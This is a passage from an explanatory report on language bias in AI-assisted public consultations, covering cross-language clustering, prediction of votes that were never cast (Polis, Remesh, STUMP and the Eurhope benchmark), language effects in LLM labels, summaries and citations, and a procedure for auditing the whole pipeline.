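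Deciding when a cluster has no match is difficult. The ticket-machine cluster will also have a nearest English cluster, perhaps one about ticket prices, and merging the two would be a mistake. A similarity threshold can prevent this but is easy to set badly. Guembour and colleagues merged clusters whose central sentences were within a distance of 0.32, which they took to correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.68. For embeddings of length 1, it corresponds to about 0.95. This stricter threshold may be why merging only reduced the number of clusters from 2,398 to 2,360. A bilingual reader should check each match and each decision to leave a cluster unmatched. Matching every language's clusters to the English ones saves work, but it can impose the English categories on speakers of other languages.

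Some tools can move every noise comment into its nearest cluster, but this would put the comments about ticket machines under another subject. Reading the noise comments is safer, and the team can limit the work by reading all of them in the languages with few comments and a random sample in English. The team should also publish the share of noise in each language. If HDBSCAN leaves out 45% of the English comments and 80% of the Portuguese ones, the clusters describe English speakers much better, whatever the overall silhouette score is.

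The cheapest solution for this city may be to have bilingual readers go through all 1,000 French and Portuguese comments, which takes a little over eight hours at half a minute each. They can label concerns without a minimum cluster size and add the 40 comments on night buses to the English cluster. Reading alone isn't feasible for a consultation with 24 languages and tens of thousands of comments. The best use of a limited budget there is probably to cluster each language separately and have a reader for each one check the matches and the noise.

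## Predicting votes that participants never cast

A concern shared by a few people doesn't need its own cluster if everyone can vote on it. One Portuguese speaker could propose a Portuguese menu for the ticket machines, and the other residents could agree or disagree. But in a large consultation, hardly anyone votes on every proposition. Many platforms therefore rely on preference inference, predicting how a participant would vote on a proposition they never saw. When the predictions use embeddings, a language identity signal can change them.

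Most possible votes are never cast. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in Taiwan's consultation on Uber voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 comments, or about 5%. The research dataset for Eurhope, a consultation of young Europeans in 22 languages, has 4,366 propositions. Voting on all of them would take 12 hours at ten seconds per vote, a pace that *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) calls optimistic. The 54,421 participants cast 892,273 votes, about 16 each, so more than 99.6% of the 237.6 million possible votes are missing.

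### How Polis and Remesh fill the gaps

Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If eight people agree (1) and two disagree (−1), the average is 0.6, and the software enters 0.6 for everyone who hasn't voted on that statement. The rule ignores the statement's wording, so embeddings can't affect it. The filled-in votes affect only the map of participants, because Polis calculates agreement from the votes that people cast. Language can still matter, because if all ten voters speak Portuguese, every French speaker gets the Portuguese speakers' average.

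Remesh, the commercial platform behind the Global Dialogues, uses predictions in the percentages it reports. Remesh's *Hidden Insights* describes showing each participant eight to ten randomly selected responses and predicting how the whole group would have voted. The calculation, according to Remesh's *Percent Agree*, gives each participant a score for every response:

1. If the participant agrees with a response, the score is above zero. If they disagree, it is below zero.
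2. Participants also choose between pairs of responses, which moves the scores up or down.
3. Software infers the missing scores from the pattern of votes.
4. The published percentage is the share of participants whose score is above zero.

The predictions also affect later stages. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025), the agreement figures for each group of participants come from the completed table. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes using inferred preferences to find representative responses, which a language model then summarises.

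Remesh's help page mentions only collaborative filtering, which predicts votes from other votes. The 2023 description of its main model adds a language model, so the text of a response also affects the prediction. This appears to be the approach of Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. They designed their model, STUMP, to carry what it learns from one language to another. In a simplified form, it predicts the chance that participant i agrees with proposition j as

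chance of agreement = σ(uᵢ · Weⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the proposition's embedding, W is a table of weights that reduces it to fewer numbers, and uᵢ is a list of numbers describing the participant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and uᵢ until the formula fits the known votes. If the shortened embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and the participant's list is (2, −1), their product is 1.7 and the predicted chance is 0.85.

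STUMP learns W from votes, so it can learn to ignore a proposition's language, but only if some people have voted on propositions in several languages. If Croatian speakers vote only on Croatian propositions and English speakers only on English ones, the votes provide no direct evidence that two propositions in different languages should get the same answer.

Counting scores above zero can also distort a total even when each prediction is sensible. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 participants has a 60% chance of agreeing. "Agree" is the best guess for everyone, so the count shows 100% approval, although only about 60% would agree. Averaging the probabilities would give the right share, provided they are reliable.

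### Copying the nearest vote

The nearest-neighbour rule is the easiest way to see what an embedding can do to a prediction. To fill in a missing vote, the software finds the most similar proposition on which the same person did vote, and copies that vote:

predicted vote on j = the person's vote on j*, where j* has the largest eⱼ · eⱼ*

*Citizens consultations*, the collection that contains the Eurhope propositions, includes an English proposition for a fiscal union that could collect taxes and issue debt, and a Croatian one that makes nearly the same proposal. Another English proposition would give the European Parliament full lawmaking and budgetary powers. Suppose a participant agrees with the Croatian proposition, disagrees with the one about Parliament, and never sees the English proposition on fiscal union. The votes and similarities below are invented.

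| Proposition voted on | Vote | Similarity without a language signal | Similarity with a language signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal union, in Croatian | Agree | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Powers of Parliament, in English | Disagree | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Without a language signal, the software copies "agree". With the language offsets of length 1 from the earlier example (last column), it copies "disagree". The completed table then records a person who supported a fiscal union in one language as opposing it in another. With these similarities, any offset longer than about 0.59 changes the vote.

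Such errors don't necessarily cancel out across participants, because the software may copy everyone's vote from the same wrong proposition. Suppose 100 people are in this position, and 70 of them agreed with the Croatian proposition and 40 with the one about Parliament. The software would predict 70% approval of the English proposition without the language signal and 40% with it.

### The Eurhope data

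The Young European Federalists (JEF Europe) and the civic platform Make.org ran Eurhope from May to September 2023, with support from the European Parliament. The *Final report of the online consultation* reports 1,500,330 votes and 5,069 proposals, of which moderators approved 4,313. The 22 languages are all the official languages of the European Union except Irish and Maltese.

In September 2026, the team that prepared the Eurhope votes for research published a benchmark of preference inference covering 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh, and four new ones. Eurhope is the largest and the only multilingual one. The new data also include a German debate on taxation and French consultations on healthcare and foreign digital interference.

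The benchmark keeps only votes for and against, which probably explains much of the difference between its 892,273 votes and the official total. Leaving out neutral votes also changes what approval means. If 45 people support a proposition, 25 oppose it and 30 are neutral, approval is 45% in the official count but 64% in the benchmark. The dataset also needs some cleaning, since its first hundred propositions include several exact duplicates and dozens of entries marked as tests.

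For each consultation, the researchers trained the models on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose settings and kept 15% for testing. They compared six kinds of model:

- **Collaborative filtering** uses the votes of people who voted alike, or the votes on propositions that drew similar votes.
- **Nearest neighbour** copies a vote from the most similar text, as above.
- **Factorisation machines** learn a list of numbers for each participant and proposition from votes alone.
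- **STUMP** does much the same but starts from text embeddings.
- **SBGCL**, a graph neural network, treats votes as positive and negative links between participants and propositions.
- **Qwen3-8B**, a language model, receives a person's known votes and predicts the next one. Eurhope would have needed about 250 million predictions, so the researchers used this model on only three smaller consultations.

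### Three measures of the whole result

The usual score for such models is accuracy, the share of withheld votes they predict correctly. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on "agree" votes and its accuracy on "disagree" votes. If 90% of votes are "agree", a model that always predicts "agree" has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Neither score shows whether the mistakes cancel out. The benchmark's example is a model with 75% accuracy that reduces a proposition's approval from 80% to 40%. The accuracy must be measured across more than one proposition, because at least 40% of the predictions on that proposition would have to be wrong. Suppose there are two propositions with 100 votes each, and the model wrongly predicts that 40 supporters of the first oppose it and makes 10 mistakes on the second. It has predicted 150 of 200 votes correctly.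 If the 40 mistakes on the first proposition had been split evenly between the two directions, accuracy would be the same but approval would still be 80%.

A change of that size would matter in a real consultation. According to the *Final report of an unprecedented participatory engagement campaign for young citizens* (2024), the organisers drew Eurhope's main list of popular ideas from proposals with more than 65% support. Proposals with 30–60% support and substantial opposition could go on the list of divisive ideas instead.

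The benchmark therefore adds three measures of the collective result.

**Approval rate hit ratio** is the share of propositions whose approval rate, after the model has filled in the missing votes, is still statistically plausible given the votes people cast. The range of plausible rates is the 95% Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed approval rate, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96. If 160 of 200 voters approve, the interval runs from 74% to 85%. A completed table with 78% approval counts as a hit, and one with 40% as a miss.

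**Consensus distortion** measures how much the predictions change agreement in demographic groups, such as age groups or supporters of different parties. Lower scores are better. Suppose 70% of younger and 70% of older participants approve of a proposition, but a model predicts 90% and 50%. If the groups are the same size, total approval is still 70%, but the predictions show a 40-point gap between two groups that approve equally.

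**Community stability** measures whether people who voted alike stay grouped together once the missing votes are filled in. The researchers group participants who cast at least ten votes by how they voted, choosing the number of groups with the best silhouette score. They then group the same people by the completed table, using the same number of groups, and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups.

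### Accurate models can distort the result

Balanced accuracy predicted these measures poorly. It accounted for only 5% of the variation in approval rate hit ratios (R² = 0.05), 13% in consensus distortion between political groups, and 14% in community stability.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Collective measures |
|---|---|---|
| SBGCL | Highest | Fifth on approval rates and community stability, sixth on consensus distortion |
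| Collaborative filtering | High | Among the worst on most measures, but with the best community stability |
| Nearest neighbour | Limited | Good on approval rates and consensus distortion, worst on community stability |
| STUMP | Slightly below SBGCL | Much less distortion than SBGCL |

The R² values combine results from very different consultations, so the relationship within any one consultation could be closer than they indicate. SBGCL's rankings are more direct evidence, since a team that chose the most accurate model would have passed over several that distorted the result less. The researchers consider STUMP the best compromise.

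None of the models did well enough to justify treating its predictions as votes. The natural target for the approval rate hit ratio is 0.95, since it uses a 95% interval, but no model exceeded that on any dataset. A factorisation machine had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points on a scale of 100. The best average community stability was 0.229, so most of the original grouping disappeared.

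That last figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Groups based on ten votes per person may be unstable anyway. The researchers could test this by randomly splitting each person's real votes in half, grouping people by each half, and comparing the results. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which models that learn hidden factors from votes can produce a polarised pattern that the votes don't contain. Researchers should therefore check any clear division in a completed table against the votes people cast.

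Collecting more votes would solve only part of the problem. In the three consultations with demographic data, the researchers gave the models 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes per person, and then gave them every vote. Balanced accuracy and consensus distortion improved as the models received more votes, but approval rate hit ratios and community stability hardly changed.

### What the benchmark says about language

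The researchers also analysed Eurhope, a real multilingual consultation, language by language and found that the models performed better for some languages than others. The article names the languages that fared worse only in a supplement, and its main text doesn't attribute the differences to embeddings. The analysis doesn't establish that language splitting caused them. Models have less data to learn from in languages with few participants, and approval may be harder to predict in languages whose speakers disagree more.

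Comparing the models can help separate these causes, because collaborative filtering, standard factorisation machines and SBGCL never use the text. If these three also perform badly on Croatian, the embedding can't be the whole explanation. If only nearest neighbour and STUMP do, the embedding is the most likely cause. The researchers could then translate the Croatian propositions into English, embed them again and see whether the gap shrinks.

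The nearest-neighbour and STUMP models used either LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, or Blair and colleagues' preference-trained encoder. Neither encoder produced a model that was clearly best overall. The results on Eurhope are also not a fair test of preference training, because the encoders differ in other ways. The preference-trained encoder has 1.2 billion parameters, compared with LaBSE's 110 million, and Blair and colleagues tested it only in English. It might recognise opposing views better in English but handle Croatian worse. Training LaBSE on preferences and comparing it with the original LaBSE would isolate the effect.

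The overall averages are weak evidence about the effect of language because 13 of the 14 consultations are in a single language. The consensus distortion results exclude Eurhope because the benchmark has no demographic data for its participants.

The researchers tested the models by withholding votes that people had cast, which could also make predictions across languages look more accurate than they are. People had seen every proposition they voted on. If a platform mostly shows people propositions in their own language, most of the test votes will be on those propositions, while most of the missing votes will be on propositions in other languages. A better test would withhold all of a participant's votes on propositions in one language and predict them from the rest.

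### Raw votes can mislead too

Platforms can reasonably reply to these criticisms that results without predicted votes are misleading too. In one of the Remesh consultations, 307 participants cast 7,547 votes on 1,296 propositions, or about six votes per proposition. If four of six people approve, the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 90%. That is too wide to rank a thousand propositions, and a model that uses the same people's responses to other propositions may well do better.

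Raw votes are also biased when the people who see a proposition don't represent the population. One Eurhope participant proposed, in Lithuanian, that everyone should learn Lithuanian. Suppose only 40 people voted on it, all from Lithuania, and 32 approved. The raw approval rate of 80% would be a poor estimate of opinion among young Europeans. Weighting the votes by country, as Eurhope's organisers did, can't fix this if nobody from the other countries has voted. A model that predicted little support elsewhere would probably be closer to the truth, but its prediction would count as a miss under the approval rate hit ratio, because that metric uses the votes already cast as its reference.

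The reply therefore weakens the approval rate hit ratio as a measure of accuracy, especially where people saw propositions selectively, but it doesn't show that the predictions are right. Consensus distortion compares predictions with real votes that the model hadn't seen, so the sparsity of the raw votes can't explain poor results on that measure, although small groups make the comparison noisy.

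Prediction is less useful for propositions with many randomly assigned votes. If Eurhope had shown propositions at random, the approval rate of a typical one with 200 votes would have been accurate to within about seven points without any model. Organisers can get estimates like this by showing each proposition to a random sample of participants in every language, with a checked translation. Forty votes from each of 22 languages would come to 880 votes per proposition. That is too many for all 4,366 propositions but feasible for a shortlist of 50, which would need 44,000 votes, about 5% of the number in the dataset.

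Halpern and colleagues propose another way to use scarce votes. Their algorithm uses earlier votes to choose which comments to show next, then selects a list that represents large minorities as well as the majority. If 51% of participants support one set of comments and 49% support another, a list of the most popular comments contains only the first set. Their rule for a list of k comments is that if at least 1/k of participants agree on a comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. In tests on Polis and Reddit data, the algorithm produced representative lists even though each person voted on only a small fraction of the comments.

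The guarantee does little for very small language groups. With 10,000 participants and a list of ten comments, a group needs 1,000 people to qualify. If only 300 participants speak Portuguese, the list would need 34 comments before the rule protected them. Participants must also understand the comments they vote on, so the algorithm still requires translation.

Researchers who have only a table completed with predicted votes can still check whether their conclusions depend on those predictions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) takes an analysis of Remesh data and repeats it on votes from an experimental citizens' assembly, where every participant voted on every opinion in their group. Those groups had only four or five members, so they are a limited substitute for a large consultation. A city could run a more realistic test by asking 200 residents,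 including enough speakers of each language, to vote on the same 30 translated propositions. It could then hide most of the votes from the model, have it predict them, and compare predicted with actual approval in each language.

If the model passes, the city can publish each estimate with its interval and the number of real votes. If it fails for Portuguese speakers, the city can still use the predictions to decide which propositions to show them next. A wrong prediction wastes a few seconds of a participant's time, and the participant's own vote replaces it.

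## Naming groups, choosing quotations and writing the summary

Most people read the results of a consultation without looking at the votes or the clusters. They see a heading, a number, a few quotations and a paragraph of summary. Any of these can introduce framing dominance, even if every comment is in the right cluster.

Suppose the city's software has correctly grouped 100 comments in favour of free buses. As in the first example of framing dominance, the 90 English comments argue that the scheme is worth the cost, while the ten Portuguese comments say people have a right to get to work. A report that puts all 100 under the heading "Free buses are worth the cost" leaves out the argument made in the Portuguese comments.

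### Choosing typical comments

Software often illustrates a cluster with the comments nearest to its centre. Put the 90 English comments at position 0 on a line and the ten Portuguese ones at position 1:

centre = (90 × 0 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.1

Each English comment is 0.1 from the centre and each Portuguese comment is 0.9, so every "typical" quotation will be in English. If the smaller language makes up a share p of the comments, its comments are 1 − p from the centre and those in the larger language are p. The smaller language therefore gets no quotations whenever p is below one half, even if 49 of 100 comments are in Portuguese. Real comments are more scattered, so a few Portuguese ones might be close to the centre, but they would probably be the ones most like the English comments.

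The gap between the two positions could reflect different arguments or only a language offset. If it is only an offset, the report loses no argument, though Portuguese speakers still don't appear in it. The organisers can't tell which it is from the distances alone.

Labels often depend on the same selection. If a language model names the cluster from the five comments nearest to the centre, its input is entirely in English. Choosing five comments at random would be fairer, but there is a 58% chance that none of them would be in Portuguese, and with ten the chance is still 33%.

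### Labels in the peacebuilder dialogues

The best evidence on the language of labels and summaries comes from *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which describes a project that brought together more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The organisers first held a separate dialogue for each of three groups (Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians living in the West Bank or Gaza) and then a joint one.

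In each dialogue, participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. The software picked out statements with support across the relevant groups. A GPT-4 model then turned these into a short list in two steps, first extracting the distinct ideas and then writing a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own words where possible. The prompt for the second step included examples of the style the organisers wanted.

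An earlier version of this pipeline had worked well entirely in English. For the Hebrew and Arabic dialogues, the team had to decide whether to keep the English prompts and examples, and it ran two small experiments to find out:

1. The team compiled plausible statements in each language.
2. Native speakers with experience of writing prompts translated the English prompts and examples.
3. The team ran versions of the pipeline with different combinations of English and translated material.
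4. Native speakers, who didn't know which version had produced which output, chose the set that best reflected the content, culture and language of the original statements.

In every case, the reviewers preferred the output when both the prompts and the examples were in their own language. An organiser who writes an English prompt and asks for the answer in Arabic may therefore get a worse summary than one who has the prompt translated. The experiments were small, and Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research. They don't report how many reviewers took part or how strong the preferences were. The reviewers may also have been responding partly to more natural prose, since the translated examples showed the model good Hebrew or Arabic. Newer models might depend less on the language of the prompt, and a city could check this in an afternoon by repeating the comparison.

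The joint dialogue used Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. The team drafted its questions in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers refine them. Google Translate also translated participants' statements during the live session, with no human check. The organisers told participants this and asked them to write clearly and briefly. The team then ran similar small experiments on the trilingual pipeline but doesn't report which version the reviewers preferred, so the clear result applies only to the single-language dialogues. Native speakers compared the final statements across all three languages and with the originals.

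That review could not catch every translation error. If a live translation garbled a Hebrew statement, Arabic speakers might have voted against it, and the software would then have dropped it before any reviewer compared the versions.

After the separate dialogues, the team compared the groups' values and visions and gave the common ones short English labels. Two of them show how much a label can hide:

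| Shared label | Israeli Jews | Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens of Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal rights regardless of origin or nationality | Justice and equality among individuals | Justice, equality and liberation for all |
| Independence | Two democratic countries that cooperate on security and the economy | An independent Palestinian state | Recognition of the State of Palestine |

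Someone who read only the label "equality" would miss "liberation", which appears in only one of the three groups' statements. Konya and colleagues warn that each label names only a theme the statements share and doesn't make them equivalent. They print the full statements next to the labels, in the original language and in English, so readers can see the differences.

When facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the first dialogue, they also disagreed over one word. The Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept the other side justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Some reviewers worried that this would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. The group agreed that "justification" meant claiming that the attack was morally right, while "explanation" meant a neutral account of its causes. The participants' statement was itself open to both readings, so a better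 encoder or translation would not have settled the disagreement.

### Minority views in a summary

Even in one language, summaries tend to capture unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a benchmark of 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it suited policymakers.

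The researchers trained a small model on these 4,500 annotations to predict such ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The models' overall scores were similar, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority views by asking participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and, separately, by embedding the opinions and selecting the 10% most isolated from others with the same stance or topic.

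| Group compared with everyone else | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| Opinions isolated in the embedding space | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |

Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the gaps. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale. A loss that large would be noticeable to the people concerned, but a loss of 0.02 would be hard to notice.

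The main reason for caution is the scoring model, whose scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next best model). People who thought their opinion was unusual often sounded uncertain, and the scoring model might rate any summary as a poor match for "I'm not sure". Asking the people in the minority to rate the same summaries would show how much of the gap is real.

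All the participants lived in the United States, and the opinions the paper quotes are in English. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare languages and can't show whether a Portuguese comment fares worse than an English one with the same content. It does suggest that the ten Portuguese supporters of free buses start at a disadvantage simply because their reason is rare. The two methods of finding minorities had less than 10% overlap in the people they selected. A city that checks only the comments with isolated embeddings would miss most of the people who feel that others don't share their view.

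### Which comments a model relies on

Organisers increasingly ask for summaries with references, so that a reader can trace each sentence to a comment. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether a document's language affects how often models cite it. They started with short English reports in which each sentence cites one document, and kept only the sentences whose citations passed two checks. They then translated the cited document, left all the others in English, and checked whether a model would still pick the right one. These are the results for three of the six models when the question was in English:

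| Language of the right document | Llama-3.3 70B | Gemma-3 27B | Aya23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| French | 77.4% | 79.0% | 48.5% |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 78.4% | 43.2% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 74.0% | 22.4% |

The paper calls this a preference for English. Some of it may reflect weaker comprehension of Swahili, which Aya23 doesn't officially support. Either way, the summary would cite someone other than the Swahili-speaking resident. When the question wasn't in English, the models tended to favour documents in the question's language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, they did best when the right document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English.

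In another test, the models had to choose between a relevant and an irrelevant document. With both in English, Gemma-3 27B chose correctly 94.4% of the time. This fell to 86.2% when only the relevant document was in Spanish and rose to 97.4% when only the irrelevant document was in Spanish. The three largest models chose the relevant document at least 86% of the time in every language, although the paper's introduction says models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents.

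Disagreement between sources has a much larger effect. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When the English article lacked a fact, the commercial models found it in the other article regardless of the question's language. The researchers then planted a different version of the fact in the English article. The models gave the other article's version more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English, by an average of 55.7 percentage points. Swapping the two versions between the articles didn't remove the effect.

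Suppose French-speaking residents write that the night bus feels safe and Portuguese-speaking residents write that it doesn't. If models treat comments as they treated these articles, an official could read that the bus is safe when asking in French but unsafe when asking in Portuguese. Neither study tested this. The models answered factual questions from a handful of documents, whereas a summary draws on many comments. Organisers can also instruct the model to report disagreement.

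Embedding similarity explains little of this behaviour. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, English questions were about as similar to the English versions of the right documents (0.579) as to the translations (0.577 to 0.589), so the encoder gave English no advantage. Questions in other languages were more similar to documents in the same language (0.64 to 0.65) than to English ones (0.57 to 0.60), so similarity might contribute there. However, *Where's Waldo?* reports no significant association between embedding similarity and the preference for the language of the question. Removing the language signal from the embeddings may therefore change which comments reach the summary model without changing which of them it relies on.

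Training can nearly eliminate the preference but may not suit opinions. One method in *Where's Waldo?* reduced the gap for Llama-3.1 8B from 63.0 percentage points to 1.5 by rewarding the original fact over the planted one. The researchers could do this because they knew which fact was planted. When residents disagree about the night bus, neither view is planted, and the summary should report both. A model trained to choose one account consistently could report the same side in every language.

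### What users noticed in AskThePublic

People who use such tools notice the choice of sources. *Towards Effective EU E-Participation* (Sprenkamp, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes AskThePublic, a chatbot that answers questions about public feedback on European Commission initiatives. It embeds the user's question, retrieves the comments with the highest cosine similarity, has GPT-4o-mini write an answer, and shows the sources alongside it. The team interviewed 11 people from five EU countries who had tried it.

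Most liked the tool, but all 11 users questioned how it selected its sources. One asked why four seemingly random universities should represent 1,000 responses. Another received comments only from Germany and Slovakia and saw no reason to include Slovakia. A third would have preferred three points from three different countries. The last two complaints call for opposite changes, because one user wanted the sources to reflect each country's importance and the other wanted variety.

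The developers acknowledge that retrieval favours comments in the language of the question, as the biased search encoders described earlier did. The answer to a question in German may therefore overrepresent comments written in German. The system answers in the user's language but does not translate the comments in the sources panel, so a reader may be unable to check those written in other languages.

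Eleven interviews are too few to establish how often the sources were unbalanced. The participants also had no previous experience of this kind of work and rated their view of the EU at 8 out of 10 on average. Their complaints are better evidence about trust, because they show that even people who view the EU favourably want to know why they are reading these comments and not others.

### The language of the request

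A summary model may also have its own political slant, which can depend on the language of the organisers' prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten on neutral instructions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages between them. As an invented example, on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for), a model's neutral passages on immigration might average 0.1 in English and 0.4 in Thai. Each comparison uses a single model, language and topic, so an ordinary language offset in the embeddings should largely cancel out.

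The neutral point shifted with the language on every topic. Of the systematic variation, 62% involved language and only 12% involved the choice of model. The models shifted in similar ways, so changing the supplier wouldn't remove the problem. A fixed correction for each language wouldn't remove it either, because the direction of a language's shift could reverse between topics, such as democracy and gender.

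These percentages cover only the systematic differences, which made up 12% of the total variation. The other 88% occurred within single combinations of model, language and topic, where the ten requests differed in genre, focus and wording. An organiser could therefore change a summary more by rewriting the English prompt than by translating it. The researchers also used only one translation of their prompts, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of word choice. Replacing one prompt word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language.

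In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) found similar instability with a questionnaire. Five models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which places respondents on an economic and a social scale, in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in the other languages than in English, though some of those pairs had nearly equal scores in English. On the economic scale, where lower scores are further left, GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored −5.71 in English and −7.43 in French.

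Most of the clear shifts remained after a new translation of the questionnaire. Rewording it in the same language changed some results more, and GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting advice websites in five European languages and found very few significant differences. How much language matters depends on the questions.

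Neither experiment gave the models comments to summarise. Comments may well constrain a model more than a request to write about immigration from nothing. The studies are still a good reason not to assume that a separately generated Portuguese edition of a report matches the English one. A city could test this by asking for ten summaries of the same 100 comments in each language, varying the wording of the request. If the right to reach work appears in nine of the Portuguese summaries and three of the English ones, the language of the request affects which reasons the council reads. If it appears in six of each, but only when the prompt asks for "reasons", the wording matters more than the language.

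### Comparing the remedies

Organisers can intervene at four points. The table applies each remedy to the 100 supporters of free buses.

| Remedy | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas for quotations | A Portuguese comment appears in the report | The heading can still mention only cost |
| Labels drafted in several languages | The heading covers both reasons | All the quotations can still be English |
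| Originals beside translations | Portuguese speakers can spot a bad translation | Nobody sees the comments that were left out |
| Participants' approval | Portuguese speakers can reject the summary | People who don't vote have no say |

**Quotas** are the easiest remedy. The software finds the centre of each language's comments, rather than of the whole cluster, and quotes the comment nearest to it. In the example, this gives one comment at position 0 and one at position 1. The disagreement among AskThePublic's users shows that organisers have to decide what the quota is for. A quota by country would separate Portuguese speakers from Brazil and Portugal, who may agree, and a quota by language can produce two quotations that make the same point. It is usually better to base the quota on the reasons people give and use language as a check. A reader who finds that the Portuguese quotation repeats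 the English one can then look for a Portuguese comment that adds something. Two quotations side by side may also suggest two equal camps, so the report should state that 90 people gave one reason and ten the other.

**Drafting labels in several languages** helps organisers choose a cluster's heading. A Portuguese speaker, or a model with a Portuguese prompt, names the cluster from the Portuguese comments before seeing the English label. If the two drafts are "Worth the cost" and "A right to reach work", neither fits everyone, so the organisers can call the cluster "Support for free buses" and list the two reasons below. The peacebuilders' blind comparison supports using native-language prompts for this, although it tested statements, not cluster names. Labelling 40 clusters in 24 languages would need 960 drafts, but a team can avoid most of these by drafting only in languages with several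 comments in the cluster.

**Printing originals beside translations** lets readers check the organisers' work. AskThePublic shows why both versions are necessary, because most readers can't use an original without a translation. Printing both doesn't affect which quotations are chosen, and it can put people at risk. If only one resident of a district writes in Lithuanian, printing the original could identify them. The team should ask permission first or print only the translation.

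**Participants' approval** is the only one of the four that tests the finished text on the people it describes. In the peacebuilder project, every participant in the final vote voted on every statement, so no votes were predicted. The organisers judged each statement by its approval in the least favourable group, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one. The five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement in every group, and the five messages to residents of the region had at least 84%.

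The same rule would reveal a problem with the bus summary that total approval doesn't show. If 81 of the 90 English speakers and two of the ten Portuguese speakers approve, total approval is 83%, but approval among Portuguese speakers, the lowest group, is 20%. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten voters (the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%), but it is still a good reason to ask the eight who didn't approve what is wrong.

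High approval doesn't prove that a summary is complete. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so a summary can get more votes if it leaves out whatever is in dispute. Everyone would probably approve "Buses matter to our city," for example. Agreement is also the wrong test for a summary that has to report opposing views, since a supporter of free buses shouldn't have to endorse the opponents' case. It is better to ask participants "Does this summary include your view and your reason for it?" and give them space to add what is missing. They should answer about the version in their own language, because they can judge that one.

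A city with little money could start with the quotas and a second set of labels, which need only a few hours of a bilingual reader's time. It could hold the approval vote only on the summary that goes to the council, early enough to rewrite the text if one language group rejects it.

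## Auditing the whole pipeline

Every step of a pipeline can do well when tested separately, and the final report can still be misleading. If translation, embedding, clustering and summarising each handle 95% of comments correctly, and their errors fall at random, only about 81% of comments are handled correctly at all four steps. In practice, the errors may fall mostly on one small language group. An audit should therefore trace comments from the residents' original words to the findings in the final report.

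### The audit in order

1. Record every model, prompt and setting.
2. Draw a sample of comments from each language.
3. Have bilingual readers group the sample without seeing the software's output.
4. Swap the language of some comments and see which ones change group.
5. Rerun the pipeline with other encoders and other random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices.
6. List the findings in the draft report and mark any that changed.

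The record has to be detailed enough for another team to repeat the run. It should give the exact versions and dates of the translation system, encoder and language model, along with the prompts, seeds and clustering settings. Versions are easy to get wrong. *Consult*, an official record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the government's consultation tool and names its language model as GPT-4o. But the "model version" it lists is the version of the programming interface, which doesn't identify the version of the model.

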